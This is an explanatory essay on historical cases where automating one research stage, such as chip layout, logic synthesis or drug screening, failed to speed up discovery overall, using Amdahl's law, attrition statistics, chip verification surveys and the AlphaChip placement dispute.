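# Historical cases where automating one stage of research did not speed up discovery as a whole

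## Research as a chain of stages

Since the 1970s, engineers and scientists have automated single steps in several kinds of research: laying out computer chips, synthesizing chemical compounds, testing those compounds as possible drugs, determining protein structures and reading genomes. These steps became tens to millions of times faster or cheaper. The research as a whole improved far less, and drug development got worse by one important measure. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new US-approved drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law. Economists who model how AI will affect research and development now have to decide how much weight to give this record.

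Research of this kind is a chain of stages, in which the output of each stage is the input to the next. A chemist makes a compound, a biologist tests it on cells, another team tests it in rats, and a hospital eventually gives it to volunteers. The bottleneck is the stage that limits how fast or how cheaply the whole chain yields results. It might be the slowest stage, the most expensive, or the one where most projects fail, and in drug development people disagree about which of these is the bottleneck.

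### Three measures of speed

A claim that some kind of research has become faster can be based on any of three quantities: the cost of a single operation at one stage, such as a chemical test or a circuit simulation; the time from an idea to a finished result; or the number of useful results, such as approved drugs or working chips, per dollar spent on the whole process, including failures. Automation acts directly on the first.

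Throughput, the number of items a stage handles per unit of time, is easy to mistake for elapsed time, which is how long each item takes. Suppose a laboratory must expose cells to a compound for three days before reading the result. If it adds nine incubators to its one, it can test ten times as many compounds a week, but each test still takes three days.

Recent figures from the drug industry show how far the measures can come apart. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, counted 79 new active substances that reached the market somewhere in the world in 2025. The count for 2023 was 69, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*. Yet the time a drug spends in clinical development went from 9.7 years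 in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024 and then up to 10 in 2025, as an IQVIA executive reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). More drugs arrived per year, and each took slightly longer. (Thirty of the 79 launched only in China, so even "useful results" depends on whose patients one has in mind.)

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to work out how much a faster stage reduces total time comes from computing. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued for building better single processors rather than coupling many together, because some of the work in a program has to run in sequence however many processors are available. Other people drew Amdahl's law from this argument.

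Let T be the time the whole process takes, p the share of that time spent in one stage, and s the factor by which somebody speeds that stage up. The other stages take (1 − p)T, as they did before. The improved stage used to take pT and now takes pT/s. Add the two, divide the old total by the new one, and T cancels:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose one stage of a ten-year project takes two years, so p = 0.2, and engineers make that stage 1,000 times faster. The stage now takes less than a day, but the project still takes about eight years. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.0002), or about 1.25.

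Further improvement at that stage can't help much, because the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), or 1.25 here, as s grows without limit. A tenfold improvement would already have given 1.22. Speeding up one stage can double the speed of the whole process only if that stage takes up at least half the time to begin with. The same arithmetic applies to money if p is the stage's share of the budget.

The formula assumes that stages run one after another and that the amount of work is fixed, but research often breaks these assumptions. When two stages run side by side, speeding up the shorter one saves no time, so the formula can overestimate the gain. It can also underestimate it, because people with a better tool seldom just do the same work faster. A weather service with more processors runs a finer simulation, and a laboratory with a cheap test runs it on a million compounds instead of ten thousand.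 The formula does not measure whether the extra work is worth doing.

Finally, the law assumes that the unautomated stages take as long as they did before, which is false when work piles up in front of them. Suppose two stages each handle 10 items a week, and automation raises the earlier one to 100. The later stage still finishes 10 a week, so output does not change, but the queue between them grows by 90 items a week and reaches 4,680 after a year. If the later stage takes items in order, an item that joins the queue at that point will wait 468 weeks, or nine years.

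In practice, laboratories switch the machine off for part of the week, or pick the most promising items and discard the rest. If they can pick well, the surplus is useful, because choosing from 100 items is better than choosing from 10. Otherwise, the money spent on the extra 90 items each week is wasted.

Drug trials also have delays between stages, though milder ones. The IQVIA Institute's latest figures show that the gap between the end of one trial and the start of the next grew by three months. An executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials blames late decisions and unprepared teams, and says such delays can cancel out gains made within trials. His employer sells help with these handovers, so his explanation warrants more caution than the measured gap.

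### Assembly and filtering

In some chains, every stage adds to a single product. Chip designers, for example, write down what a chip should do, turn that into circuits, check the circuits, arrange them on silicon and release the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. If they find a fault along the way, they normally send the design back for repair. For chains like this, Amdahl's law is a fair first guide to how much a faster stage will speed up the whole chain.

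Drug development starts with many candidates and discards nearly all of them, which the industry calls attrition. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an estimate by EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, that only one or two of every 10,000 substances synthesised in laboratories become medicines.

When each research stage filters candidates for the next, speeding up an early stage can deliver nothing but more failures. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory produces 100 drug candidates a year, 10 of which would work in patients. The next stage has room for all 100, so it receives all 10 good ones. Automation then raises production tenfold to 1,000, but the added candidates come from less careful chemistry, and the number that would work only doubles to 20. The next stage still has room for only 100. If it chooses among the 1,000 at random,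 it will receive two good candidates on average, down from 10.

The outcome depends almost entirely on that random choice. If a test ranked candidates roughly by how well they would work in patients (drug researchers call this predictive validity), the next stage could take the top 100 and get most of the 20. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it covers only time and assumes that the quality of a stage's output stays the same.

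### The stages of drug development

Work on a new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on, most often a protein. Researchers then screen a compound library, a stored collection of chemicals, for anything that acts on the target. A compound that shows activity in this screen is a hit, and a hit good enough to develop further is a lead. In lead optimisation, chemists make many variants of the lead to find one that is potent, reaches the right tissue and does not look poisonous.

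The next stage is animal testing. Researchers usually look first for signs of efficacy in animal models of the disease and then study safety in several species, according to *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review of one antipsychotic drug's development.

The remaining drug candidates are tested in people. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early human testing, describes the three conventional phases. Phase I raises the dose step by step in a small number of healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase II gives the drug to a small group of patients to see whether it works and at what dose. Phase III tests it again in a larger group at the dose meant for treatment. The company then files for approval.

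*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculates success rates from the data company Citeline's records of 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The right-hand column below is derived from his figures and shows how many programmes have to enter each stage for one to reach the market.

| Stage | Share that passes | Entrants per approval |
|---|---|---|
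| Phase I | 47.3% | 15 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 7 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 2 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7% chance that a programme entering Phase I ends in an approval. Other estimates differ, including the IQVIA Institute's 10.8% for 2023, a composite based on the phases that programmes completed that year. Chancellor counts a drug once for every disease in which a company tries it. Rates also vary widely around the average, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for drugs against blood disorders.

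These rates have not risen. Chancellor traces the overall success rate from 10.4% in a 2014 study to 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7%. Some of the decline may reflect good management, since companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit, which lets them drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. If that explained the whole decline, the remaining candidates should do better in later phases, but success in Phases II and III also fell.

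Over a longer period, clinical failure rates show little net change. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 25 publications and found that on average 89.7% of candidates failed in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. They attributed about 77% of failures to biological causes such as poor efficacy or toxicity. They conclude that animal tests predict human results badly. Several of them work for organisations that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing, and the data alone cannot establish this conclusion because they exclude candidates that animal tests rightly stopped. Still, most of the drugs that failed in people had passed every earlier test.

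IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years and lists slow patient enrolment among the causes. Filipova and colleagues cite an average of more than 13 years for the whole process. The two figures come from different samples, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of about three years for everything before the first human volunteer. If automation eliminated all the time spent on finding a target, screening, chemistry and animal testing, the whole process would take 10 years instead of 13, a 1.3-fold speedup.

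IQVIA's *A New Look at R&D Productivity* calculates cost per approval by broadly following a method from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka, Dunwiddie and colleagues, 2010). The analyst works backwards from one approval to the number of candidates that must enter each earlier phase, as in the table, multiplies each number by the phase's cost per candidate, and then adds a charge for the years the money is tied up. A cheaper operation lowers the cost per candidate at one stage, but one approval still requires 15 entrants to Phase I unless the operation also produces better candidates. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 75% of drug research spending goes on candidates that fail.

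### Possible verdicts on a case

When one stage of research becomes vastly faster but the whole process does not, there are at least three possible explanations. The automation may have had no effect on the whole process, because the stage was never the bottleneck or because the extra output was worthless. It may have sped up the whole process much less than it sped up the stage, as in the ten-year project that became an eight-year one. Or the whole process may have got worse for an unrelated reason, and would have got even worse without the automation.

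That last possibility is a serious one in drug development. Chancellor points out that companies tend to pick the easy diseases first and that every approved drug raises the standard for the next. Suppose growing difficulty alone would have halved the number of drugs per dollar over a decade, while automation raised it by a factor of 1.25. The number of drugs per dollar would then fall by 37.5%. A critic would conclude that automation had failed, even though it had produced the largest gain possible under Amdahl's law.

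The same defence could be made for a tool that did nothing. Choosing between the verdicts requires an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, either from a comparison with firms or fields that did not adopt it or from a measurement of how the candidates it produced fared in later stages. Such comparisons can also reveal a gain that does not show in the overall figures. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports better Phase I results for small companies that used AI than for similar companies that did not, in a year when success rates across the industry did not change. The group was small, and firms that adopt a new tool early may differ from the rest in other ways.

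Long delays make it harder to judge whether a new tool sped up discovery. At an industry meeting covered by the biotechnology magazine GEN (2006), a Dr. Forster acknowledged that new research technologies had arrived just as productivity fell, but thought this might be coincidence. He proposed judging the technologies in five to ten years, once the drugs they had helped to find were in clinical trials. Any effect on approvals would take longer to appear. If a drug takes 13 years to develop, a tool first used in 2006 could not have contributed to an approved drug until about 2019.

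## Automated chip design up to 1999 and the gap in designer productivity

Chip design is the oldest of these cases and probably the one where automation helped most. A chip is a piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires between them. In the early 1970s engineers designed circuits in pencil, and draftsmen then turned them into a layout, the exact pattern of shapes that the factory prints on the silicon layer by layer. The trade history *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (Electronic Design, 2002) begins with drafting tables and rubylith, a red film that draftsmen cut into those shapes by hand.

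Moore (1979) recalled in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI?* that manufacturing had been the bottleneck in the early years of the integrated circuit. At the same conference, Lattin (1979) of Intel described a new bottleneck in design. *VLSI Design Methodology* reported that one layout designer completed five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections, and that the rate had fallen as chips grew. Lattin calculated that a chip with 100,000 transistors, which factories would soon be able to make, would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

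### What each tool took over

SPICE, a 1973 program from the University of California, Berkeley, predicts how a circuit will behave before anyone builds it. It describes each transistor by an equation that relates its current to its voltages, requires the currents to balance at every junction, and solves all the equations again for each small step in time. This is accurate but slow. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, recall that Intel's version could handle a few hundred transistors. The company's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000, so engineers could simulate only small pieces of it.

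The next advance was a design method that Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published in a textbook around 1980. Its simplified design rules gave the minimum width and spacing of every shape as multiples of a single length. A designer who followed the rules could ignore most details of the factory. Mead (1979) wanted a "clean, standard interface" between many small design groups and a few manufacturers.

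The textbook also taught a strict use of the clock, the regular pulse that keeps a chip's parts in step. If every signal settles before the next pulse, an engineer can check what a circuit computes without also checking when each signal arrives. Intel's engineers adopted this approach, and Gelsinger and colleagues credit it with splitting an unmanageable problem between logic designers, who worried about correctness, and circuit designers, who worried about speed.

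Automatic placement and routing took over much of the drawing of chip layouts in the 1980s. Engineers kept a library of cells, small finished layouts for one logic gate each (a circuit that performs an elementary operation such as AND or OR). A placement program arranged the cells in rows, and a routing program drew the wires between them. Intel used TimberWolf, a placement program from Berkeley, for the 386 processor, released in 1985.

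TimberWolf used simulated annealing. In the basic form of this method, the program swaps cells at random and measures the change in total wire length. It keeps any swap that shortens the wires. If a swap lengthens them by Δ, the program still keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number that the program gradually lowers. It accepts many bad swaps early on, which lets it escape from arrangements that no single swap would improve, but almost none by the end.

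Logic synthesis, which spread in the later 1980s, automated the step before layout. For Intel's 80286, engineers wrote a program that described what the chip should do, then translated it into circuits by hand. They laboriously compared the two versions signal by signal at every clock pulse, and had to make every later change in both. Synthesis software produces the gates directly from the written description. Intel used it for much of the 386's control logic, and for the 486, released in 1989, the team aimed to go from description to layout without drawing circuit diagrams.

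Adoption was uneven because hand-drawn circuits could still be faster or smaller. Intel's layout designers still worked by hand on the parts of the 386 that moved and combined data. Digital Equipment Corporation still used hand-crafted methods to design its Alpha and StrongARM processors. Grundmann, Dobberpuhl and colleagues describe these methods in *Designing High Performance CMOS Microprocessors Using Full Custom Techniques*.

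### An adder from description to layout

An adder shows how these steps fit together. An engineer who wants to add two 32-digit binary numbers writes a single line, in effect "s = a + b". The synthesis program expands this into logic for each pair of digits a and b, along with the carry c from the previous pair:

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, which is binary for two. The two lines share the term a XOR b, so each pair of digits needs five gates and the whole adder needs 160. In this simple version, the last digit can be computed only after 31 carries. If the engineer requires a faster adder, the program can use a larger arrangement that computes the carries in parallel.

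The placement program then finds positions for the 160 cells, and the routing program connects them. Other software estimates the delay along each wire and checks that the answer arrives before the next clock pulse.

A common hand-designed 32-bit adder uses 28 transistors per bit, or 896 in all. A layout designer who drew ten transistors a day would need about 90 working days to draw them all separately, but only about three to draw the circuit for one bit and copy it 31 times. Intel's engineers used this kind of repetition for arithmetic circuits, as Chan, Chowdhary and colleagues explain in *Challenges of CAD Development for Datapath Design*.

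Lattin had proposed extending this method to whole processors. The 8086's designers drew about 6,600 of its 29,000 transistors and copied the rest, a ratio of 4.4 total transistors to each one drawn. He thought a ratio between 10 and 20 was possible and would cut the layout of a 100,000-transistor chip from 60 person-years to five. Much of the saving would therefore come from drawing fewer transistors rather than drawing faster.

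### The design productivity gap

By the mid-1990s chip companies had all of these tools, but the industry's planners still believed that design was falling behind. In *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the number of transistors on leading chips was growing 58% a year. Designer productivity, the number of transistors one designer could handle in a year, was growing only 21% a year for processors, by its estimate. This difference became known as the design productivity gap.

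To keep project times the same, companies have to increase the number of designers by about 30% a year (1.58/1.21). Over ten years the number of transistors grows 97-fold and productivity 6.7-fold, so the team has to grow more than 14-fold. A team of 100, roughly the size of the one that designed the 486, would pass 300 people in a little over four years and reach 1,400 in ten. The association considered teams of more than 250 to 300 people inefficient and hard to manage, so companies could not rely on hiring for long, and its working group agreed that "a crisis is approaching".

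The warning had been circulating for at least a year. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), William Spencer, who headed the US chip makers' research consortium SEMATECH, showed a March 1996 chart with rounded figures of 60% and 20%, which he presented as the consensus of a group of design experts.

One response was to reuse finished blocks. A company keeps or buys a complete design for part of a chip, such as the circuit that controls a data connection, and inserts it into a new chip. If such blocks make up nine-tenths of the chip, the team designs only the remaining tenth, and transistors per designer can rise almost tenfold without anyone designing circuits faster. Synthesis made reuse easier because engineers could run an old written description through a new factory's cell library, according to the trade site Design & Reuse.

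The Semiconductor Industry Association set a target of raising reuse from 40% in 1997 to 90% in 2012. Hamid (2012), in *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless*, reported that reused blocks could by then make up more than 90% of a chip's gates. This is a vendor's figure for some chips, not an industry average, but it suggests at least part of the industry reached the target on time.

### The cost of a chip without the tools

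The national roadmap's international successor attempted the counterfactual estimate that most of these cases lack. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) took a chip for a handheld organiser with three million logic gates. It estimated a design cost of about $15 million in 2001, against $342 million if nothing had improved since 1990. The calculation relied on productivity figures from the market researcher Gartner/Dataquest:

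| Change | Year | Gates per designer per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1990 | 4,000 | |
| In-house placement and routing | 1993 | 5,550 | 1.4-fold |
| "Tall-thin" engineers | 1995 | 9,090 | 1.6-fold |
| Reuse of small blocks | 1997 | 40,000 | 4.4-fold |
| Reuse of large blocks | 1999 | 56,000 | 1.4-fold |
| Linked tools from synthesis to layout | 2001 | 91,000 | 1.6-fold |

A tall-thin engineer follows a design through every level, from its function to its layout. The chip would take 750 designer-years at 1990 productivity and 33 at 2001 productivity. The salaries and software costs ITRS assumed come to about $460,000 per designer in 2001. Multiplying that figure by the designer-years gives the two cost totals to within about 1%.

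Tools in the narrow sense account for surprisingly little of this gain. Placement and routing and the linked tools together give a 2.3-fold gain, while the two kinds of reuse give 6.2-fold. Reuse, which means designing less of each chip from scratch, also includes the largest single gain on the list. The contributions are not really separate, though, because better tools made reuse practical.

Companies also would not have spent the $342 million if the improvements had never been made. They would have designed smaller chips or filled the space with something repetitive, such as memory. The ITRS acknowledged that designers might otherwise have had to settle for "less valuable content".

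In another respect, the estimate understates what automation achieved, because its 1990 baseline already includes SPICE, the Mead and Conway rules and the early synthesis tools. At the rate in Lattin's forecast, the 486's 1.2 million transistors would have needed about 720 person-years for layout alone. The true figure would be lower because part of the chip was memory, but a team of about 100 could not have produced it with 1979 methods.

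### Disputes over the figures

Harry Foster, a specialist in checking chip designs who worked for a maker of design software, argued that the crisis never came. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, attributed the 1997 warning to SEMATECH and gave its growth rates as 40% and 20%. In an earlier talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, he had assumed 58% and 41%, in what he called an optimistic view. Small differences in annual growth matter a great deal after ten years:

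| Figures | Transistors per chip, yearly growth | Designer productivity, yearly growth | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Seitz | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 58% | 21% | 14-fold |
| Foster, 2013 | 40% | 20% | 5-fold |
| Foster, earlier talk | 58% | 41% | 3-fold |

The 58% annual growth rate looks like a rule of thumb, since it matches doubling every 18 months. Transistor counts on Intel's processors grew more slowly. Gelsinger and colleagues list 2,300 transistors in 1971 and 3.1 million in 1993, which implies growth of about 39% a year.

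The productivity figure is also uncertain. Dataquest's series implies that productivity grew 39% a year from 1990 to 1997, nearly twice the 21% that the industry association had published for processors. ITRS also cited a Japanese estimate of new logic produced per designer in 1999 that was six times Dataquest's figure. Numetrics, a company with a commercial interest in measuring design work, objected to the unit itself. It found little correlation between a chip's transistor count and the effort needed to design it, partly because analog circuits need far more work per transistor than digital ones.

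The later roadmap cost estimates drew similar criticism. In *DAC 2011* (Semico, 2011), a market research firm reported complaints that a widely shown ITRS slide on design costs was based on one company and one design. Better data were hard to find because companies seldom publish costs that competitors could use.

A chart in Foster's slides, *Trends in Functional Verification* (2017), shows design productivity rising by five orders of magnitude after 1985, but it compares the number of transistors factories produced with the number of electronic engineers. This measure goes up when a factory makes more copies of an old chip, even if nobody has designed anything.

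Surveys of team size are more useful. According to Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis*, the average peak number of design engineers on a project was 32% higher in a 2020 survey than in 2007, a rise of about 2% a year. The 1997 forecast implied 30% a year, or a 14-fold increase per decade. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecast concerned the most advanced chips and the survey averages over all kinds, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with such slow growth.

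Not everyone in the industry agreed that the problem had gone away. McGrath (2006), in *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP*, quotes an executive who thought the gap was still growing, though he had a commercial interest in the claim because his company sold design software meant to close it. He described the gap as one between what the market wanted and what designers could supply, which can persist as long as customers want more than they can get.

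### Bigger chips from bigger teams

Automation did not make chip design cheap, whether or not the productivity gap became a crisis. The 486 took about 100 people to design in the late 1980s. By the Pentium II era of the late 1990s, when a chip had 7.5 million transistors, design involved hundreds of people, according to AFCEA, a communications and electronics association. In 2001, the ITRS called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress in semiconductors. Designing a chip then routinely cost tens of millions of dollars, while the one-off costs of preparing to manufacture it were just reaching one million.

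Budgets kept rising afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a recent estimate for the most advanced kind of chip, but notes that large companies that have reusable blocks do not have to spend that much on one chip.

These budgets paid for chips with far more transistors, so the cost per transistor could fall steeply even as the cost per chip rose. Customers may not value the extra transistors in proportion to their number. ITRS cited a half-serious "Law of Observed Functionality", by which transistor counts grow exponentially while usefulness grows only linearly. Although the law is an aphorism rather than a measurement, it is a reason not to treat transistors per designer as a measure of useful results.

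Projects did not become much shorter either. Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor division, wanted the new tools so that the company could keep bringing out a new processor every two years, according to Gelsinger and colleagues. The ITRS targets similarly called for the time to design a new chip to fall only from 12 months in 2001 to nine in 2016, even though output per designer on a ten-person team was to rise almost 100-fold, from 1.2 million to 117 million transistors a year.

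## Chip verification and manufacture as the limits since 2000

Faster design tools did not make chip projects much shorter, partly because they sped up writing a design far more than checking it. Functional verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design meets its specification, now takes roughly half of a project's time. The chip then spends months in a factory, and design software cannot shorten that stage.

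### Why checking grows faster than writing

A chip stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, and the values of all its bits at one moment make up its state. A design with n bits of storage has 2^n possible states. A small processor might keep 32 numbers of 32 bits each in its registers, the storage nearest the arithmetic circuits, which gives 1,024 bits and about 10^308 possible states. An engineer can double the number of registers by changing one number in the design's written description, but this squares the number of possible states.

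Simulation reaches hardly any of a chip's possible states. If a company runs 10,000 computers for a year, and each simulates 1,000 clock cycles a second, together they pass through at most 3 × 10^14 states. For a circuit with only 64 bits of storage, that is about one in 58,000 of the possible states. Each additional bit halves this fraction unless the company doubles the number of computers.

The problem is smaller than the number of states suggests. Many states never occur in use, and many others differ in ways that don't matter, since the wiring that moves a number around usually works the same whatever the number is. Engineers therefore try to cover distinct kinds of behaviour instead of every state. But the kinds of behaviour also multiply when units are combined. Ten units that can each be idle, busy, waiting or restarting have about a million combinations.

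### What each kind of check can miss

The 32-bit adder described earlier has no storage, but it has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

In simulation, a program computes the circuit's outputs for chosen inputs. A piece of code called a testbench supplies those inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Simulation misses any bug that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Suppose the adder fails only when a carry starts at the lowest digit and travels through all the others. A random pair of numbers causes this with probability 1/4 × (1/2)^31, or about once in 8.6 billion tries, but an engineer who thinks of the case can test it immediately by adding 1 to the largest number the adder accepts. Simulation is also slow. A simulator that runs at 1,000 pulses a second takes nearly 12 days to simulate one second of a chip that runs at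 a billion pulses a second.

Constrained-random testing generates random inputs that follow set rules, such as that every instruction must be legal. Engineers can make awkward values, such as the largest number, come up more often. They also list situations that the tests should reach and measure coverage, the share of those situations reached so far. Tests with complete coverage can still miss a situation that nobody listed.

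Formal verification treats the circuit and its specification as statements in logic. The software either proves that they agree for every input or finds an input for which they differ. The adder is easy to prove correct. If each digit's circuit gives the right sum and carry whenever it receives the right carry, the whole adder is right in all 2^64 cases. On large designs the search can require more time or memory than any computer can provide, so teams usually prove properties of single blocks, or of behavior over a limited number of clock pulses. A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified.

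In hardware emulation, engineers load the chip design into a special machine that imitates it much faster than a software simulator can. They can then start an operating system on the design before the chip is made. However, emulation tests the design only with the software they choose to run, and it does not reproduce the finished chip's analog behaviour or exact delays.

A design can pass all of these checks and still fail. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, published on Verification Academy, a training site of the design-software maker Siemens, attributes the hardest failures to interactions between hardware, software, power and security features. Different teams may have checked each of these correctly but separately.

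### The verification surveys

The longest record of how well chip verification works is a series of surveys that Wilson Research Group has run since 2007, first for Mentor Graphics and then for Siemens, which acquired Mentor. Their main measure of results is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose chip goes into production without another manufacturing run to correct it.

| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
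|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, but 26% in 2018 | about two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The success rates up to 2020 come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and both 2022 figures come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2023). Harry Foster, the Siemens specialist who denied that the design productivity gap ever happened, gave the 2024 figures and the earlier data on delays in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. He reported the latest success rate in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

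Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from alarming results. According to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company wrote the questions and analysed the answers of 597 participants, but left its account team's customer list out of the sample. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that the user can rewire after manufacture, and 320 on chips with a fixed design. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people.

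The steep fall is also hard to compare with the earlier record. Participants came from industry lists until 2022, but from 2024 a commercial provider recruited them and screened them for experience, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, which advises caution about comparisons across the change. (The 2024 report instead describes a random sample from industry lists.) Some of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore reflect the change in participants. The recruitment method stayed the same during the drop from 14% to 5%, but an especially large number of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which need a lot of checking. Siemens does not claim to have found a single cause.

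The stable decade before 2020 is probably better evidence than the recent collapse. Chips grew enormously, yet about the same share worked the first time, partly because companies added engineers. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2016 survey reports that the average number of verification engineers at a project's peak had grown 10.4% a year since 2007, against 3.6% for designers. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2022 survey gives rates of 6.2% and 2.7% for 2007 to 2022. Both rates for verification engineers compound to an increase of about 2.5 times, so nearly all of the growth came before 2016.

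Verification took 55% of project time in 2016. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2018 survey reports 53% for that year. By 2022 an average project had about one verification engineer per designer, and designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers do only verification, it takes about three-quarters of the two groups' combined labour. Under Amdahl's law, a tool that did all the remaining design work instantly would reduce that labour by about a quarter, a 1.34-fold gain. Some processor projects have five verification engineers per designer, and the gain there would be only 1.09-fold if designers divide their time in the same way.

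### Months in the factory

After tape-out, the factory makes masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. It then builds the layers on a disc of silicon by repeatedly adding material, printing a pattern with light and etching part of the material away. Each layer must be built on the one below, so a factory with more machines can make more chips but can't finish the first one much sooner. Workers then cut the disc into chips, package them and test them, and engineers try their software on the finished chips.

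A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, according to a February 2025 Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia as *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*. A customer can pay substantially more for faster manufacture.

If the chip does not work, engineers have to find the fault in a device whose internal signals they can barely observe. They then correct the design, check the correction, order new masks and wait again for the chip to be manufactured. A small wiring fault may require only a few new masks.

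This delay is one reason verification takes so long. A chip company that stops checking too early may lose half a year, whereas a software company can often repair a released program within a day. If the chip company considers only time, an extra month of checking is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of a six-month second run by more than 17 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the company also considers money.

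### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues shows how they reached this figure. They collected the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of factory equipment, adjusted it for work unrelated to semiconductors, and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. They defined research productivity as

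research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers

Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Because the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while this rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting industry-wide research spending give declines between 8-fold and 26-fold. Leaving many companies out of the early figures would exaggerate the decline, so the economists included once-important firms such as Fairchild.

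The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about three million. Research effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors per chip for each researcher still rose about 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

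Their estimate covers research on manufacturing as well as design, so it can't show which stage the extra effort went into. But it does show that the industry needed more researchers to sustain Moore's law, even as design became increasingly automated over decades.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first stage of chip design to use machine learning was already heavily automated. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described a new Google program that decides where to put macros, large blocks such as memories, before other software places the small cells around them. The researchers published the program in *Nature* in June 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip.

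The program places the macros on a grid one at a time. At the end it receives a score based on estimated wire length, cell density and wiring congestion. Over many attempts it learns to make higher-scoring placements. According to the *Nature* paper, the program produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed this in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and found that simulated annealing, which TimberWolf used, did better. A group inside Google had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, and Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, combined the two studies in a published critique.

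In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the method they had helped create. They objected that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which the program is trained on other chips first, and had used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512. They also objected that the tests stopped training early and used old manufacturing technologies. They added that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the internal Google study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum rather than a correction.

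Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work to address these objections, in a version updated in November 2025. They used Google's pre-trained model, 256 processes, twice the recommended training and newer manufacturing technology. Annealing and human experts still did better overall, and annealing used far less computing. They knew of no one else who had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

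Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the program. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in an AI chip taped out in 2020 and 25 in one taped out in 2022. They also report a blind comparison in which AlphaChip beat two commercial programs, although software licences prevent them from publishing a full comparison. The deployments show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse on the same chips. The critics have the stronger case on the evidence that outsiders can check.

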